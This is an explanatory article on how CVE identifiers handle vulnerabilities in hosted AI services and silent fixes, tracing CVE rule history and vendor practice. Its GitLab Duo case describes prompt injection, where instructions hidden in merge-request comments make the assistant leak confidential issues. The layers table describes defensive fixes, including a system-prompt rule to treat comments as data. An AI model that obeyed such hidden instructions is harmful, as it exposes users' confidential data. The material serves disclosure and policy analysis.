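# CVE identifiers and silent fixes in hosted AI services

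## What is a CVE, and what is a silent fix in a hosted AI service?

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities in software and hardware, started in 1999. Each vulnerability has a CVE ID, made up of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2025-6945. Its published entry is called a CVE Record. The shared ID lets a vendor, a researcher and a customer's security team be sure they are discussing the same vulnerability.

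The CVE system was developed around software that customers install on their own machines. A repair protects customers only once they install it, so the vendor has to tell them about it. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a hosted service: it runs on the provider's servers, and only the provider can change it. Once the provider repairs a flaw, users get the repair automatically, and the provider doesn't have to tell anyone that the flaw existed. A silent fix is a repair that the vendor does not announce as a security or safety repair. People still disagree about whether flaws in hosted services should get public identifiers. The CVE program long left cloud services out because a CVE is a notice that its recipients may need to act, as a Trend Micro spokesman explained in SearchSecurity's *Why cloud bugs don't get CVEs, and why it's an issue*.

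The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) gives the current definition of a vulnerability, which has two parts. The first covers an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (someone alters data without permission) or availability (the system stops working for its users). The second is broader and covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Behaviour with no security impact should not count. The definition does not depend on where the product runs, and the CVE Program's 2021 glossary, *Terminology*, explicitly included flaws in a "service component".

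The CVE program authorises several hundred organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign CVE IDs, each within a stated scope. Many are vendors that assign IDs for their own products. A Root oversees a group of CNAs and handles disputes about assignment. If no better-placed CNA assigns an ID, a CNA of last resort can.

### From private report to customer update

GitLab, for example, sells the same product in two forms. Software teams use it to store code and track work, either on their own servers, which GitLab calls self-managed, or on GitLab.com, which the company runs for them. The product includes a set of AI features called GitLab Duo. A researcher who goes by rogerace discovered that a user with an ordinary account could extract information from confidential issues (work tickets that only some people may read) by hiding prompts in comments on a merge request (a proposal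 to change a project's code). This is prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's interest.

The researcher reported the flaw privately through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* describes what normally happens next. HackerOne's staff check the report first. A GitLab security engineer then decides whether it is valid, in scope and new, scores its severity, and copies it into a confidential ticket for the developers. By default, this step also opens a placeholder for a CVE ID. GitLab is the CNA for its own products, and it reserved CVE-2025-6945 on 1 July 2025. At that point the number was useful only to GitLab and the researcher, as a label for a flaw they were both keeping private.

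The engineers next reproduce the attack and establish which versions it affects. Developers write the repair and a security engineer tests it. Under GitLab's *PSIRT Case Lifecycle* (PSIRT stands for product security incident response team), an inadequate fix goes back to the developers, and this repeats until a fix works. The first patch for a flaw in Open WebUI, an interface for AI models that organisations host themselves, was incomplete. Cato Networks (2026) reported the flaw on 8 October 2025, and the maintainers issued that patch on 19 October. They did not disclose the flaw until 7 November, with a CVE ID from GitHub.

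GitLab released its fix on 12 November 2025, more than four months after reserving the number, in a new version for each of the three release lines it was maintaining. The same day it published an advisory, a public notice describing the vulnerabilities, the affected versions and what to do. GitLab (2025) listed nine CVE IDs, thanked rogerace for this one, and urged every self-managed customer to upgrade immediately. Upgrading a single-server installation meant downtime, so an administrator had reason to ask how serious the flaws were.

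Two standard vocabularies help with that. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns answers to a short list of questions about a vulnerability into a score from 0 to 10. For CVE-2025-6945, GitLab answered that an attacker could work over the network, with little difficulty, from an ordinary account, but needed some action by another user. It also answered that the attack could expose a limited amount of information but could not alter data or interrupt the service. These answers produced a score of 3.5, which is low. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies the type of mistake. GitLab chose CWE-77, command injection, which describes programs that pass unchecked text to a command interpreter, so it fits the hidden comment only by analogy.

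The record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-6945* (2025), followed on 15 November, and from then on strangers could use the number:

- On 17 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attached its own assessment: no known exploitation, an attack that could be automated, and "total" technical impact. That last label sits oddly beside a score of 3.5, and a reader can see the disagreement only because both judgements hang on one ID.
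- Two companies that sell vulnerability scanners carried the flaw under the same number. Rapid7's *Gitlab Gitlab* (2025) dates from 17 November and pairs the flaw with an instruction to upgrade, while Tenable's *CVE-2025-6945* (2025) credits MITRE, the organisation that runs the program's secretariat, and the US National Vulnerability Database. A scanner of this type compares the version on a customer's machine with the affected range.
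- Ubuntu, which distributes a version of Linux, used the ID to tell its own users where they stood. In Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-6945* (2025) its security team noted that current releases do not include GitLab at all.

All of this depends on the version range, but GitLab listed the first affected version as 17.9 in the advisory and 17.8 in the record. An administrator still on 17.8 who read only the advisory would have concluded that their version was unaffected.

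The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, used to try to analyse every CVE Record and add severity scores and product lists. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST (2026) says that since 15 April 2026 it has added this information only to records that meet certain priorities, and that it no longer routinely adds a second severity score when the CNA has supplied one. For many flaws, the main severity score available is now the vendor's own.

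### The same flaw on the vendor's servers

GitLab.com ran the same code, but in the November advisory GitLab said only that the site was already on the patched version. Self-managed customers can work out their exposure window, the period during which someone could have used the flaw against them, from the dates they installed an affected version and upgraded. GitLab.com customers cannot tell from the advisory when their window closed, because GitLab gave no date for the repair.

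A more serious case followed in February 2026. The AI Gateway is the service that connects GitLab installations to AI models, and customers can either run their own or use GitLab's. A user with an account could write a definition for an automated workflow that the gateway expanded unsafely as a template, and could thereby run code on the gateway itself. GitLab scored this flaw, CVE-2026-1868, at 9.9. Customers with their own gateway had to upgrade at once. For everyone else, GitLab (2026) wrote, a fix was already in place and they needed to do nothing. (The entry in NVD's *CVE-2026-1868 Detail* (2026) shows no NVD assessment, and a copy of the database's data at GCVE (2026), a European vulnerability catalogue, has the status as "Deferred".)

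In both cases, hosted customers learned of the flaw because other customers had a fix to install. When a service has no installed edition, the early steps are the same. A researcher reports the flaw privately, engineers reproduce the attack, and developers repair it. The provider then deploys the new code. Customers have no package to download, and there is usually no version number that a scanner could check. The only remaining records are a closed ticket inside the company and whatever the researcher is free to publish.

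GitLab's procedures are similar. *Engaging with Security* requires a CVE ID for each vulnerability "impacting self-managed", meaning the installations customers run themselves, so a flaw confined to GitLab.com doesn't need one. If a flaw is more severe on GitLab.com than on self-managed installations, the researcher's bounty can reflect the higher score, but the CVE and the advisory always use the self-managed score. GitLab is, if anything, unusually open about security. Its policy is to publish the underlying tickets after a patch (30 days later according to the advisory, 90 according to the handbook).

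A fix to a hosted AI service does not always reach every customer at once. Providers often roll changes out in stages, and some let developers keep using a dated snapshot of a model. If the fix is in a newer model, a customer on the old snapshot has to switch to get it.

### Where a repair can go, and who could notice it

An AI assistant is built in layers, and the provider can often stop the same attack at several of them. Suppose a purely hosted assistant had the flaw that rogerace found.

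| Layer | A possible repair | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Train the model further to disregard instructions inside comments | A new model name or date, if the provider shows one; otherwise only different answers |
| System prompt, the standing text that the provider puts before each conversation | Add a line telling the model to treat comments as material to review, never as orders | Different answers; the new wording only if the provider publishes it or someone extracts it |
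| Input and output filters, separate checks on what goes in and comes out | Block comments that contain hidden text, or replies that contain confidential material | Stock refusals, blocked requests, replies that break off |
| Code connecting the model to tools and data | Stop the assistant opening a confidential issue while it reviews a comment from someone without access | A lookup that now fails, or a new request for confirmation |
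| The ordinary web service: accounts, pages, storage | Strip invisible text from comments before saving them | Altered comments, new error messages, changed scripts in the browser |

A permission check in the connecting code is a better repair than another line in the system prompt, because the check works whatever the model does, while the extra line only makes the attack less likely to succeed. The AI Gateway flaw was in the connecting code, so retraining the model would not have fixed it.

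Repairs to the connecting code and the web service are also the easiest to confirm from outside. A researcher can resend the original request and check that the server now returns an error instead of someone else's data. Evidence of a repair to the weights or the system prompt is statistical, because a model can answer the same input differently each time. If a hidden comment used to work three times in ten, ten failures in a row would still occur about 3% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power) even if the provider had changed nothing. A longer run of failures would not establish the cause, since the provider may have fixed the flaw, replaced the model for unrelated reasons, or blocked only the researcher's exact wording.

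All these tests require someone who already knows the attack. An ordinary customer can't easily tell a fix from the small changes in an assistant's behaviour that happen from week to week anyway. Vendors of installed software make silent fixes too, but their customers have both the old and new files, so a specialist can compare them and work out what changed. Customers of a hosted service can't make that comparison because they never receive a copy of the old version.

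### Fixing, notifying, publishing, numbering

Repairing a flaw, telling affected customers privately, publishing an advisory and assigning a CVE ID are separate acts, though arguments about silent fixes often conflate them. GitLab's *General process for the product security incident response team in patch releases* lists the patched software, the public blog post, the email to customers and the published CVEs as separate things a security release should produce. For installed software, these tend to arrive within days of each other, which is probably why people treat them as one.

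A flaw can be fixed or publicly disclosed without getting a CVE ID, and an ID can be reserved before there is a fix or a public description. When someone finds a leaked access token, GitLab's staff revoke it and privately notify its owner. They can stop there without assigning a CVE ID, because the company's view is that there is "nothing to patch". In 2021 Microsoft and the security company Wiz publicly disclosed ChaosDB, a serious flaw in one of Microsoft's cloud databases, but it had no CVE ID because CNAs generally didn't assign them to cloud flaws at the time. CVE-2025-6945, by contrast, was reserved from July to November 2025 with no public content and, for nearly all of that time, no released fix.

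A private notice goes to the customers the vendor believes are affected, and it can include details that would help an attacker if they were public. It doesn't help customers the vendor has overlooked or researchers studying similar products. A public advisory reaches both groups if they know where to look. A CVE ID adds a fixed name and a machine-readable entry in a shared list, but very little explanation. Under the CVE Program's rules, each record must point to at least one other public source about the vulnerability, and the record cannot be the first disclosure.

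That last condition limits what the program can do about silent fixes. MITRE, which also acts as a CNA of last resort, accepts requests from researchers when a supplier will not request an ID or cannot be reached, but it publishes records only for publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. If a provider finds and fixes a flaw in its own hosted assistant and tells no one, no outsider can request an ID for it.

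## Why did the CVE program leave cloud services out?

Until 2020, CNAs were not supposed to assign a CVE ID to a flaw that existed only in a hosted service, even if the provider had publicly described it. People in the field called this exclusion INC3, for the third "inclusion" decision in the decision tree that CNAs worked through before assigning an ID.

An early version of the rule appears in MITRE's guidance for CNAs, first written in 2008 (MITRE, 2014). It told CNAs not to assign an ID to a "site-specific" issue, meaning one that occurred only in an online service, on one website, or in a product available solely through hosting under the vendor's full control. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, as of January 2018, had the same test and added the principle behind it, which was that IDs were for products that customers control or can install. A CNA that was unsure could move on to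 the next question, so doubtful cases could still get an ID.

*Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), which the Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute (HSSEDI) prepared for the US Department of Homeland Security, explains why the CVE program left cloud services out. A CVE ID makes it easier for parties dealing with the same vulnerability to communicate. It would serve no purpose for a flaw in a vendor's own website, because the vendor only has to talk to its own staff and users have no patch to apply.

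HSSEDI also thought stray IDs would do some harm, because organisations that use CVE to find vulnerabilities they must act on would spend money on ones that required no action. It had already described the problems that spurious IDs cause in general. Customers contact the vendor to demand a patch, and companies bound by rules such as the payment card industry's security standard may remove software that works perfectly well.

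But HSSEDI recognized that installed software was getting harder to distinguish from hosted services, since it increasingly relied on services that the vendor ran. It proposed assigning an ID whenever a CNA couldn't tell who controlled the product, which is how the 2018 rules treated doubtful cases. The expected effect was small. About 20 stalled vulnerabilities would get IDs, and roughly 5% more IDs would later be rejected as site-specific.

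### The Board's argument over hosted services

In February 2017, Andy Balinsky of Cisco asked the CVE Editorial Board, which oversaw the program, whether a vendor that finds and fixes a flaw in its own hosted service should publish an advisory, and whether the flaw should have a CVE ID. Customers of such a service get the fixed version on their next visit. The same situation now arises with AI assistants.

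In the email thread that followed, the CVE Editorial Board's *CVE for hosted services* (2017), Kent Landfield of Intel gave the traditional answer that nobody outside the provider needed to identify the flaw, and that most providers fixed such flaws quickly. He made an exception for software that other providers also ran, because they would have to fix their own copies. Mike Prosser (2017) of Symantec agreed that flaws in hosted services got no ID under INC3, but thought the growth of these services probably justified reconsidering that rule.

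Balinsky wasn't sure there was a compelling case for change. A vulnerability scanner would never detect a hosted flaw that the vendor had patched before announcing it. An ID would mainly help people distinguish the flaw they were discussing from similar ones.

A test case came up within days. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many other sites, had leaked data from its servers' memory. Brian Martin, a veteran cataloguer of vulnerabilities who posts as "jericho", asked how anyone could write a useful CVE entry for it. People knew when the leak had been fixed but not when it had begun. Businesses might know that they depended on Cloudflare, but individual users of a service behind it, such as the password manager 1Password, might not. Art Manion of CERT, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, replied that the leak needed an ID so that people could be sure they were discussing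 the same thing, and that others could add a risk assessment later.

The CVE Team (2017), the staff who ran the program, sided with Manion. They wrote that vulnerabilities in hosted services should get CVE IDs and suggested a pilot with CNAs that ran such services.

In the Editorial Board's thread, Martin said that giving hosted flaws the CVE prefix would be "the biggest mistake MITRE has ever made" with CVE, but left open whether MITRE should track them at all. Martin argued that many organisations had no wish to track online services, and that mixing hosted flaws with others would make it painful to measure how much of the CVE list a product covered. Martin also expected it to worsen annual statistics based on CVE, which Martin already considered worthless.

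Other members worried about how people used the list. Tom Millar (2017) of US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, wanted flaws that only a provider could deal with to be clearly marked, because he had talked to too many people who treated every CVE as an audit finding. A company can close an audit finding on its own server by installing a patch, but it can't patch someone else's server. Pascal Meunier (2017) of Purdue University valued CVE for identifying root causes precisely. He and Carsten Eiram of Risk Based Security, a vulnerability intelligence company, did not want it to become a database of incidents or advisories "just because an ID would be handy".

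The argument for leaving cloud services out was reasonable in 2017. People who patched machines used CVE in their work, and they would have had to filter out entries that required no action from them and often lacked an affected version or a start date. Martin and Eiram were also willing to have hosted flaws recorded elsewhere, so they weren't arguing for secrecy.

Chris Coffin of the CVE Team replied that separate lists would create their own problems. Some software, like GitLab, comes in both hosted and installed versions, so a single flaw might need an entry in each list. Other products run partly on the customer's machine and partly on the vendor's servers, and it isn't always clear which part is at fault. Coffin suggested labelling hosted flaws within CVE instead, so that organisations could leave them out of their figures.

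The discussion then stalled for six months, until Balinsky revived it in September in the CVE Editorial Board's *CVE For Services* (2017). Kurt Seifried, then at Red Hat, favoured more transparency but saw two obstacles. Many services didn't want to admit to flaws and could generally hide them, particularly where the law restricted testing by outsiders. The services that did care already ran bug bounty programmes and would gain little from CVE.

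Millar proposed that a service flaw might merit an ID if, among other tests, people could scan or audit for it and users could take a specific action to remove it or have it removed. Coffin wondered whether that action might be to stop using the service, either because of the CVEs it had or because it had none. When a Lenovo manager asked for an example of a service vulnerability, Seifried (2017) pointed to the Cloudflare leak. In the same exchange, Manion recalled that the Board had already considered such IDs permissible but had not expected anything close to full coverage. INC3 nevertheless remained in the published rules.

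### The Cloud Security Alliance's objection

By 2018 Seifried had moved to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and was making the argument in public. In *CVE and Cloud Services, Part 1*, Seifried and Chin (2018) wrote that INC3 had worked well when companies owned the machines that ran their software. As companies moved to cloud services, more of what they depended on fell outside CVE. Seifried and Chin argued that a flaw is difficult or even impossible to track without an ID linking its workarounds, affected versions and severity scores. A provider could always publish the same facts in its own advisory, so "impossible" is too strong, but a customer using dozens of services would have had to find and read each provider's notices separately.

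Chin and Seifried (2018), in *CVE and Cloud Services, Part 2*, examined how leaving out cloud services affected companies' decisions about risk. A company that finds a vulnerability in software on its own servers can stop using the software, accept the risk, or reduce the risk by patching, adding a firewall or switching off a feature. It can do little to reduce the risk in a cloud service, because it doesn't control the machines. It can still decide whether to keep using the service, but to do that it needs to know about the provider's vulnerabilities, and without CVE IDs it had no easy way to find out. Customers therefore had to trust "blindly" that providers were fixing flaws promptly.

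This is a better argument than the one about tracking, because it concerns a decision that customers of a hosted service can make. Chin and Seifried also conceded that ordinary CVE data would be inadequate for cloud services, since usually only the provider knows which version is running. They wanted records to include information that would help a customer decide whether to stay with the provider, but did not specify what information.

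The Board was working on a change to INC3 while the Alliance was asking for comments on one. In October 2018 Lisa Olson (2018) of Microsoft proposed a new version of the rule to the Board, including a requirement that customers be able to do something after the fix to detect earlier exploitation. In the CVE Editorial Board's *So some blindspots that came up as a result of CVE* (2018), Meunier liked the document apart from that requirement. Meunier wrote that a provider can't know everything a customer might do. A customer might well decide to change providers, which the provider was unlikely to count as an available action, partly because of its conflict of interest.

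Seifried asked whether a flaw in a cloud service should get an ID if the provider can show from its logs that nobody ever exploited it. This question hardly arises with installed software. Seifried saw arguments both ways, and later pointed out that an attacker might be able to delete or alter the logs. Manion (2018) thought an ID was a good idea if something was close enough to a vulnerability and more than two people wanted to talk about it, but was not ready to give IDs to cloud breaches in which nobody had evidence of a vulnerability.

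### An exception when customers had to act

The Board settled on a narrow exception, rule 7.4.4. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020), a CNA could assign an ID to a flaw in a service that customers did not control if the CNA owned the service and resolving the flaw required "customer or peer action". The rationale was still HSSEDI's, that an ID should help two or more parties communicate. Microsoft dates the change to 2019, but the Board approved version 3.0 of the rules, which contains the exception, on 1 February 2020, and that version took effect on 5 March.

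The exception was optional, and only the provider could use it. Rule 7.4.5 barred CNAs from assigning IDs to hosted services they did not own, and CNAs of last resort had to follow the same assignment rules. A researcher turned down by a provider therefore had no other CNA to try. If the provider was not a CNA, nobody could assign an ID unless the Board approved an exception.

In July 2022 Microsoft explained how it had been applying the rule. It assigned CVE IDs to cloud vulnerabilities when it had a specific message for customers, or the whole industry, about action they needed to take. For other security and privacy incidents, it sent notices to the affected customers. Aanchal Gupta, the vice president in charge of Microsoft's security response centre, argued that a targeted notice can tell the right people exactly what to do, and that limiting who sees the details gives them time to act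 before attackers find out.

Gupta's argument about timing is persuasive while customers still have work to do, but it doesn't justify a provider staying quiet once the repair is complete. Microsoft encouraged researchers to publish their findings at that point.

### The disputes of 2021 and 2022

Pressure for a broader change came mostly from companies that look for flaws in other companies' clouds. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2021, Ami Luttwak and Shir Tamari of Wiz called for a CVE-style system for cloud vulnerabilities. Martin, writing as Jericho (2021), responded that week in *Reflections on “CVE Approach for Cloud Vulnerabilities”*. The exclusion had never been complete, since CVE already covered at least 56 flaws that were purely in cloud services or single sites, the earliest from 2000, and another 461 in hosted blockchain contracts.

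Martin had also helped build such a list, Cloutage, which the volunteer-run Open Security Foundation launched in 2010 to record hacks, outages and vulnerabilities at cloud providers. In principle, companies could use it to compare providers by how many flaws they had and how quickly they fixed them, but most providers disclosed nothing. Those that did waited until after the fix and left out how long customers had been exposed. Some said that only certain customers were affected, without giving regions or network addresses that would let customers tell whether they were among them. Cloutage recorded only a fraction of the flaws, and its readers could not act on those it listed.

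Martin thought a CVE-like list was now better suited to cloud problems that customers had to correct themselves, such as storage left open to anyone on the internet, but doubted that volunteers would keep such a list going for long. Cloutage's record supports that doubt and also shows that an outside list can do little when providers won't supply the facts.

ChaosDB, a vulnerability Wiz found in Microsoft's Cosmos DB, gave the campaign a prominent example that summer. Nir Ohfeld of Wiz told SearchSecurity that some cloud vulnerabilities require users to act, and that without a name there was no way to discuss them. Rule 7.4.4 did allow an ID in those cases, but left the choice to the provider. Researchers also had a personal stake, because CVE credits serve as a kind of résumé. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that outsiders were the only reliable source of information about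 cloud vulnerabilities.

Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, defended the existing practice. He argued that a CVE was a call to act, and that cloud users could act only in rare cases, by disabling a feature. He also said that no vendor had to disclose the details of a bug, whether its product ran in the cloud or on a customer's premises. But he thought vendors who disclosed flaws and acknowledged researchers tended to end up better off.

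The following year Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, had a dispute with Microsoft over two flaws in Azure Synapse Analytics, a cloud data-analysis service. Tenable reported the flaws on 10 March 2022 and warned that they could expose other customers' data. According to TechTarget's *Tenable slams Microsoft over Azure vulnerabilities*, Microsoft began releasing patches on 30 April without telling Tenable. Tenable said that the two companies initially seemed to agree that the flaws were critical, but that Microsoft reclassified the matter late in the process as a "best practice recommendation".

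Amit Yoran, Tenable's chief executive, accused Microsoft of silently patching one of the flaws and playing down the risk. He wrote that Microsoft privately acknowledged the severity 89 days after the first report, and only once it knew Tenable was going public. He said customers had still not heard about either flaw. Microsoft didn't respond to TechTarget's request for comment, so this is only Tenable's account.

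In CPS-VO's *Firms Push for CVE-Like Cloud Bug System*, Scott Piper, a cloud security researcher at Summit Route, rejected the old rule's premise that cloud providers could resolve every issue themselves. He and researchers at Wiz wanted a central database of cloud vulnerabilities, including the ones that providers could fix alone. Tenable's own head of research, Bob Huber, was less sure that CVE was the remedy. He said a CVE ID "may not be the exact answer" because providers typically fixed these flaws without help from users, and he cared more about disclosure. Yoran's main complaint was that Microsoft had not told its customers, and a notice without an ID would have addressed that.

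### Version 4.0 opens the program to every technology

Board members and CNA staff began rewriting the rules in mid-2022. ChaosDB and Tenable may have influenced the rewrite, and the timing fits, but this is a guess because the CVE Program mentioned neither when it announced the new rules. The program said it wanted well-organised rules that it could amend in small steps and that would work for "whatever technology comes along". It would not automatically exclude any technology, and it named cloud services, artificial intelligence and machine learning.

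The Board began voting on the new rules on 24 April 2024, and a majority had voted yes by the next day. CNAs had a 90-day grace period from 9 May, and the old rules lapsed on 8 August. By then Landfield, who had argued for the exclusion in 2017, had helped explain the change, discussing the new "technology neutral" approach with Manion on the program's podcast, in We Speak CVE's *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), which announced the company's own new policy in June, described the industry as having disclosed cloud flaws "in the past" only when customers had to act.

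The rewrite also ended the provider's veto over CVE IDs. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, still had the first chance to assign an ID or decline. If it declined, another CNA with suitable scope could assign one, preferably a CNA of last resort if the flaw was already public. The program encouraged every company to become a CNA "so they can control the message". It also wanted CNAs to lean towards assigning an ID to any significantly harmful flaw that might become public, whether or not customers needed to act, but it let each CNA decide what counted as significant harm.

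## What do the rules now ask of a vendor that has already fixed a hosted flaw?

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's operational rules took effect on 25 August 2026. Under these rules, a CNA that has fixed a serious flaw in its own hosted service should publish the flaw and give it a CVE ID, but is not required to. The program's *CNA Rules v4.0*, from May 2024, already contained most of the relevant clauses in the same words. The 2026 changes that matter here mostly concern what a researcher can do when a vendor refuses to assign an ID.

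### Binding rules and recommendations

In the rules, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation, and MAY something left to the CNA's discretion. The rules apply only to CNAs and the bodies above them. Joining the program is voluntary, so a company that has never become a CNA has no duties under the rules. A Root has to review serious or repeated breaches, and the Board can revoke a CNA's status, which is the heaviest penalty.

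Rule 4.2.3 forbids a CNA from treating the type of technology as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an ID, so "We don't issue CVE IDs for cloud services" is no longer an acceptable reason. But a CNA can still decline because it thinks the possible harm was small, or because customers have nothing to do. The second reason will come up far more often with hosted services than with installed software. The CNA doesn't have to write down its reasons unless someone opens a dispute, so outsiders will rarely know whether the type of technology was the only reason.

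Two recommendations cover when to assign an ID:

- Under 4.2.2.1, a CNA should assign one if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the product is within its scope, and the vulnerability is public or likely to become so.
- Under 4.2.2.2, a CNA should both publish a vulnerability and assign an ID if the vulnerability could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the CNA or the supplier needs to act or to assess their risk.

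Only rule 4.2.2.2 covers a silent fix, because it has no publicity condition. Rule 4.2.2.1 does have one, and a flaw doesn't meet it if nobody outside the company knows about the flaw and the company plans to keep it that way. Rule 4.2.2.2 is also broader than the old customer-action exception because it covers risk assessment. A customer who can't repair anything may still need to work out what an attacker could have read.

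It makes no difference that the vendor has already fixed the flaw. Under 4.2.7, CNAs should assign IDs to vulnerabilities, not to fixes, whether or not a fix is available. But they should not assign IDs for products that were never publicly available, such as a prototype that only the company's own staff had used.

Two mandatory rules tie the ID to publication. Under 4.2.5, a CNA must not assign an ID to a vulnerability it doesn't intend to publish, unless the vulnerability is already public or someone else will probably publish it. Under 4.2.4, a CNA must reject an ID it has assigned if nobody publishes the vulnerability. These rules keep secret entries out of the public CVE catalogue, but they also prevent a vendor from assigning an ID to a hosted flaw and sharing that ID only in a private notice to affected customers.

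These clauses let a vendor that finds and fixes its own hosted flaw stay silent, however serious the flaw was. Staying silent ignores a recommendation but breaks no binding rule, unless the vendor's only reason is that the product is a cloud service. That would break 4.2.3, but nobody outside the vendor would know there was a decision to challenge. The program leaves disclosure policy to each CNA, and a stricter rule might not achieve much, since a vendor that objected to it could leave the program.

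If the CNA does publish a record, rule 5.1.11.1 requires the exclusively-hosted-service tag when every known affected product exists only as a fully hosted service. The CNA must leave the tag off if the flaw also affects an installed edition, as GitLab's flaws did. The tag is much like the labelling Coffin proposed in 2017, and it lets a company that only wants to patch its own machines filter these records out.

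However, the tag doesn't show whether customers need to do anything. The CVE Program's newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2022), gave the example of a repaired cloud flaw that might have leaked customers' API keys, the secret codes their software uses to log in. Customers would then have to replace the keys, but a company that filtered out every tagged record would miss the one about this flaw.

### What a researcher can do after a refusal

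A vendor that is a CNA has the right of first refusal over assigning a CVE ID. If it declines, what happens next depends on whether the flaw is already public.

When a flaw is public, the vendor has 72 hours to assign an ID or refuse. If it refuses, doesn't answer, or has announced in advance that it won't assign IDs for flaws of that kind, as OpenAI has for server-side issues, a Root must decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root decides that one does, it must direct a CNA of last resort, or another CNA with suitable scope, to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

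The second time limit is open to interpretation. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026) discussed a dispute in which a vendor's CNA did not regard a reported issue as a vulnerability. Another CNA took the matter to MITRE on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. According to a clarification in the minutes, the 72 hours for assigning an ID start only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists. On that reading, the determination has no deadline, and a researcher may have to wait much longer than three days for an answer. Under the rule's text, however, the 72 hours start at the refusal, and the Board did not change that text in August.

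For a flaw that is not yet public, the next step depends on why the vendor refused to assign an ID. If the vendor says that no vulnerability exists, the researcher must use the dispute process. If the vendor accepts that the flaw is real but chooses not to assign an ID, the researcher no longer has to open a dispute, which the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0* required. Since August 2026, a requester that is itself a CNA with suitable scope can assign the ID directly, or ask a CNA of last resort to assign it and publish the record.

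The new wording is unclear about researchers who are not CNAs, because the condition may apply to both options. In practice, they can still request an ID from MITRE if their claim is unique and valid. They sometimes do this and pass the ID to the vendor before they publish.

The dispute process dates from 2022. Under the policy of the CVE Program (2022), it works as follows:

1. The researcher sends the CNA written reasons, preferably with evidence.
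2. The CNA has three business days to acknowledge them and five more to reach a decision. It can take longer if it informs the parties, but once an extension exceeds 15 business days the researcher can go to the Root.
3. A researcher who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Root, and then to the Top-Level Root, and each follows the same procedure.
4. The Council of Roots may then take the case, and its decision is final. If it declines, the Top-Level Root's decision stands.

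If everyone keeps to the basic time limits, the first three levels take up to 24 business days, or nearly five weeks. The program wrote this policy for published records, and the remedies it describes are correcting a record or marking it as disputed, so the policy fits poorly when a flaw has no record yet.

A researcher therefore gains a lot by publishing, because the question of whether a vulnerability exists then goes to a Root without a formal dispute. But many can't publish, because the vendor accepts reports only on terms that forbid it. Rule 3.2.4.2, new in version 4.2.0, addresses this by requiring a CNA to offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict the activities needed to assign IDs and publish records. A CNA that takes requests only through a bug bounty programme with a secrecy clause, for example, would lose its right of first refusal, and the researcher could go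 straight to another CNA.

Rule 3.2.4.2 doesn't release a researcher from an existing agreement to keep a flaw secret, so it mainly helps people who read the terms before they send the report.

A hosted flaw is also hard to prove once the vendor has fixed it, because a Root can no longer reproduce the attack. In 2022 the CVE Program gave this as one reason for leaving cloud IDs to the provider. Even before the fix, an outsider may be unable to test for the flaw without disrupting the service or breaking its terms of use. A researcher should save the requests, the server's responses and their dates while the flaw is still there. An email in which the vendor accepts that the flaw was real is even stronger evidence, because rule 4.1.1 recommends that other CNAs agree when a supplier determines that its own product has a vulnerability.

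### A 40-day leak, step by step

Suppose a company, ExampleCo, runs an AI assistant that exists only as a hosted service. ExampleCo is the CNA for its own products. On 1 September 2026 it introduces a file search that fetches uploaded files by number without checking who owns them. Any signed-in user who requests the right number can read another user's file. A researcher reports this on 9 October and ExampleCo fixes it on 11 October, 40 days after the flaw appeared. The company keeps logs for only 30 days, so it can't tell whether anyone used the flaw in the first ten days.

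1. **Is it a vulnerability?** Yes. The missing check is a weakness that someone could exploit, and it exposed confidential files. The question would be harder if the researcher had only talked the assistant past a content filter, because rule 4.1.6 treats bypasses of inherently imperfect detection differently.
2. **Who assigns the ID?** ExampleCo has the first opportunity. If it were not a CNA, the researcher could ask MITRE or a research organisation whose scope covers the flaw.
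3. **Can ExampleCo decline because the assistant is a hosted service?** It can't use that as its only reason.
4. **Should it publish and assign an ID?** Yes, on both grounds in 4.2.2.2. Access to strangers' files could cause significant harm, and the gap in the logs means that ExampleCo can't rule out that it did. Customers also have risks to assess. A law firm that kept client documents in the service has to decide whether to tell those clients.
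5. **Does it have to?** No. If it accepts that the flaw is real but wants no ID, the researcher can turn to MITRE, or publish first and let a Root decide.
6. **What happens if it agrees?** ExampleCo assigns an ID and must give it to the researcher. It publishes an advisory that anyone can read without logging in. The record should follow within 24 hours and must follow within 72.

The rules reserve the prefix CVE-1900- for examples, so ExampleCo's record can be CVE-1900-0001. The table compares it with a real record, CVE-2026-41105, which Microsoft published on 7 May 2026 for a flaw in its Azure cloud. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, keeps a copy of the full entry, *CVE-2026-41105* (2026).

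| Field | Invented record, CVE-1900-0001 | Microsoft's record, CVE-2026-41105 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | ExampleCo Assistant, file search | Azure Monitor Action Group notification system |
| Affected versions | From 2026-09-01 until 2026-10-11 | A single dash |
| Date of fix | 2026-10-11 | None given |
| Description | Missing authorization in the file search allowed any signed-in user to read files that other users had uploaded. ExampleCo repaired the service on 11 October 2026. | Server-side request forgery allows an attacker with an account to gain higher privileges over a network |
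| Type of weakness | CWE-862, missing authorization | CWE-918, server-side request forgery |
| CVSS score | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Tag | exclusively-hosted-service | exclusively-hosted-service |
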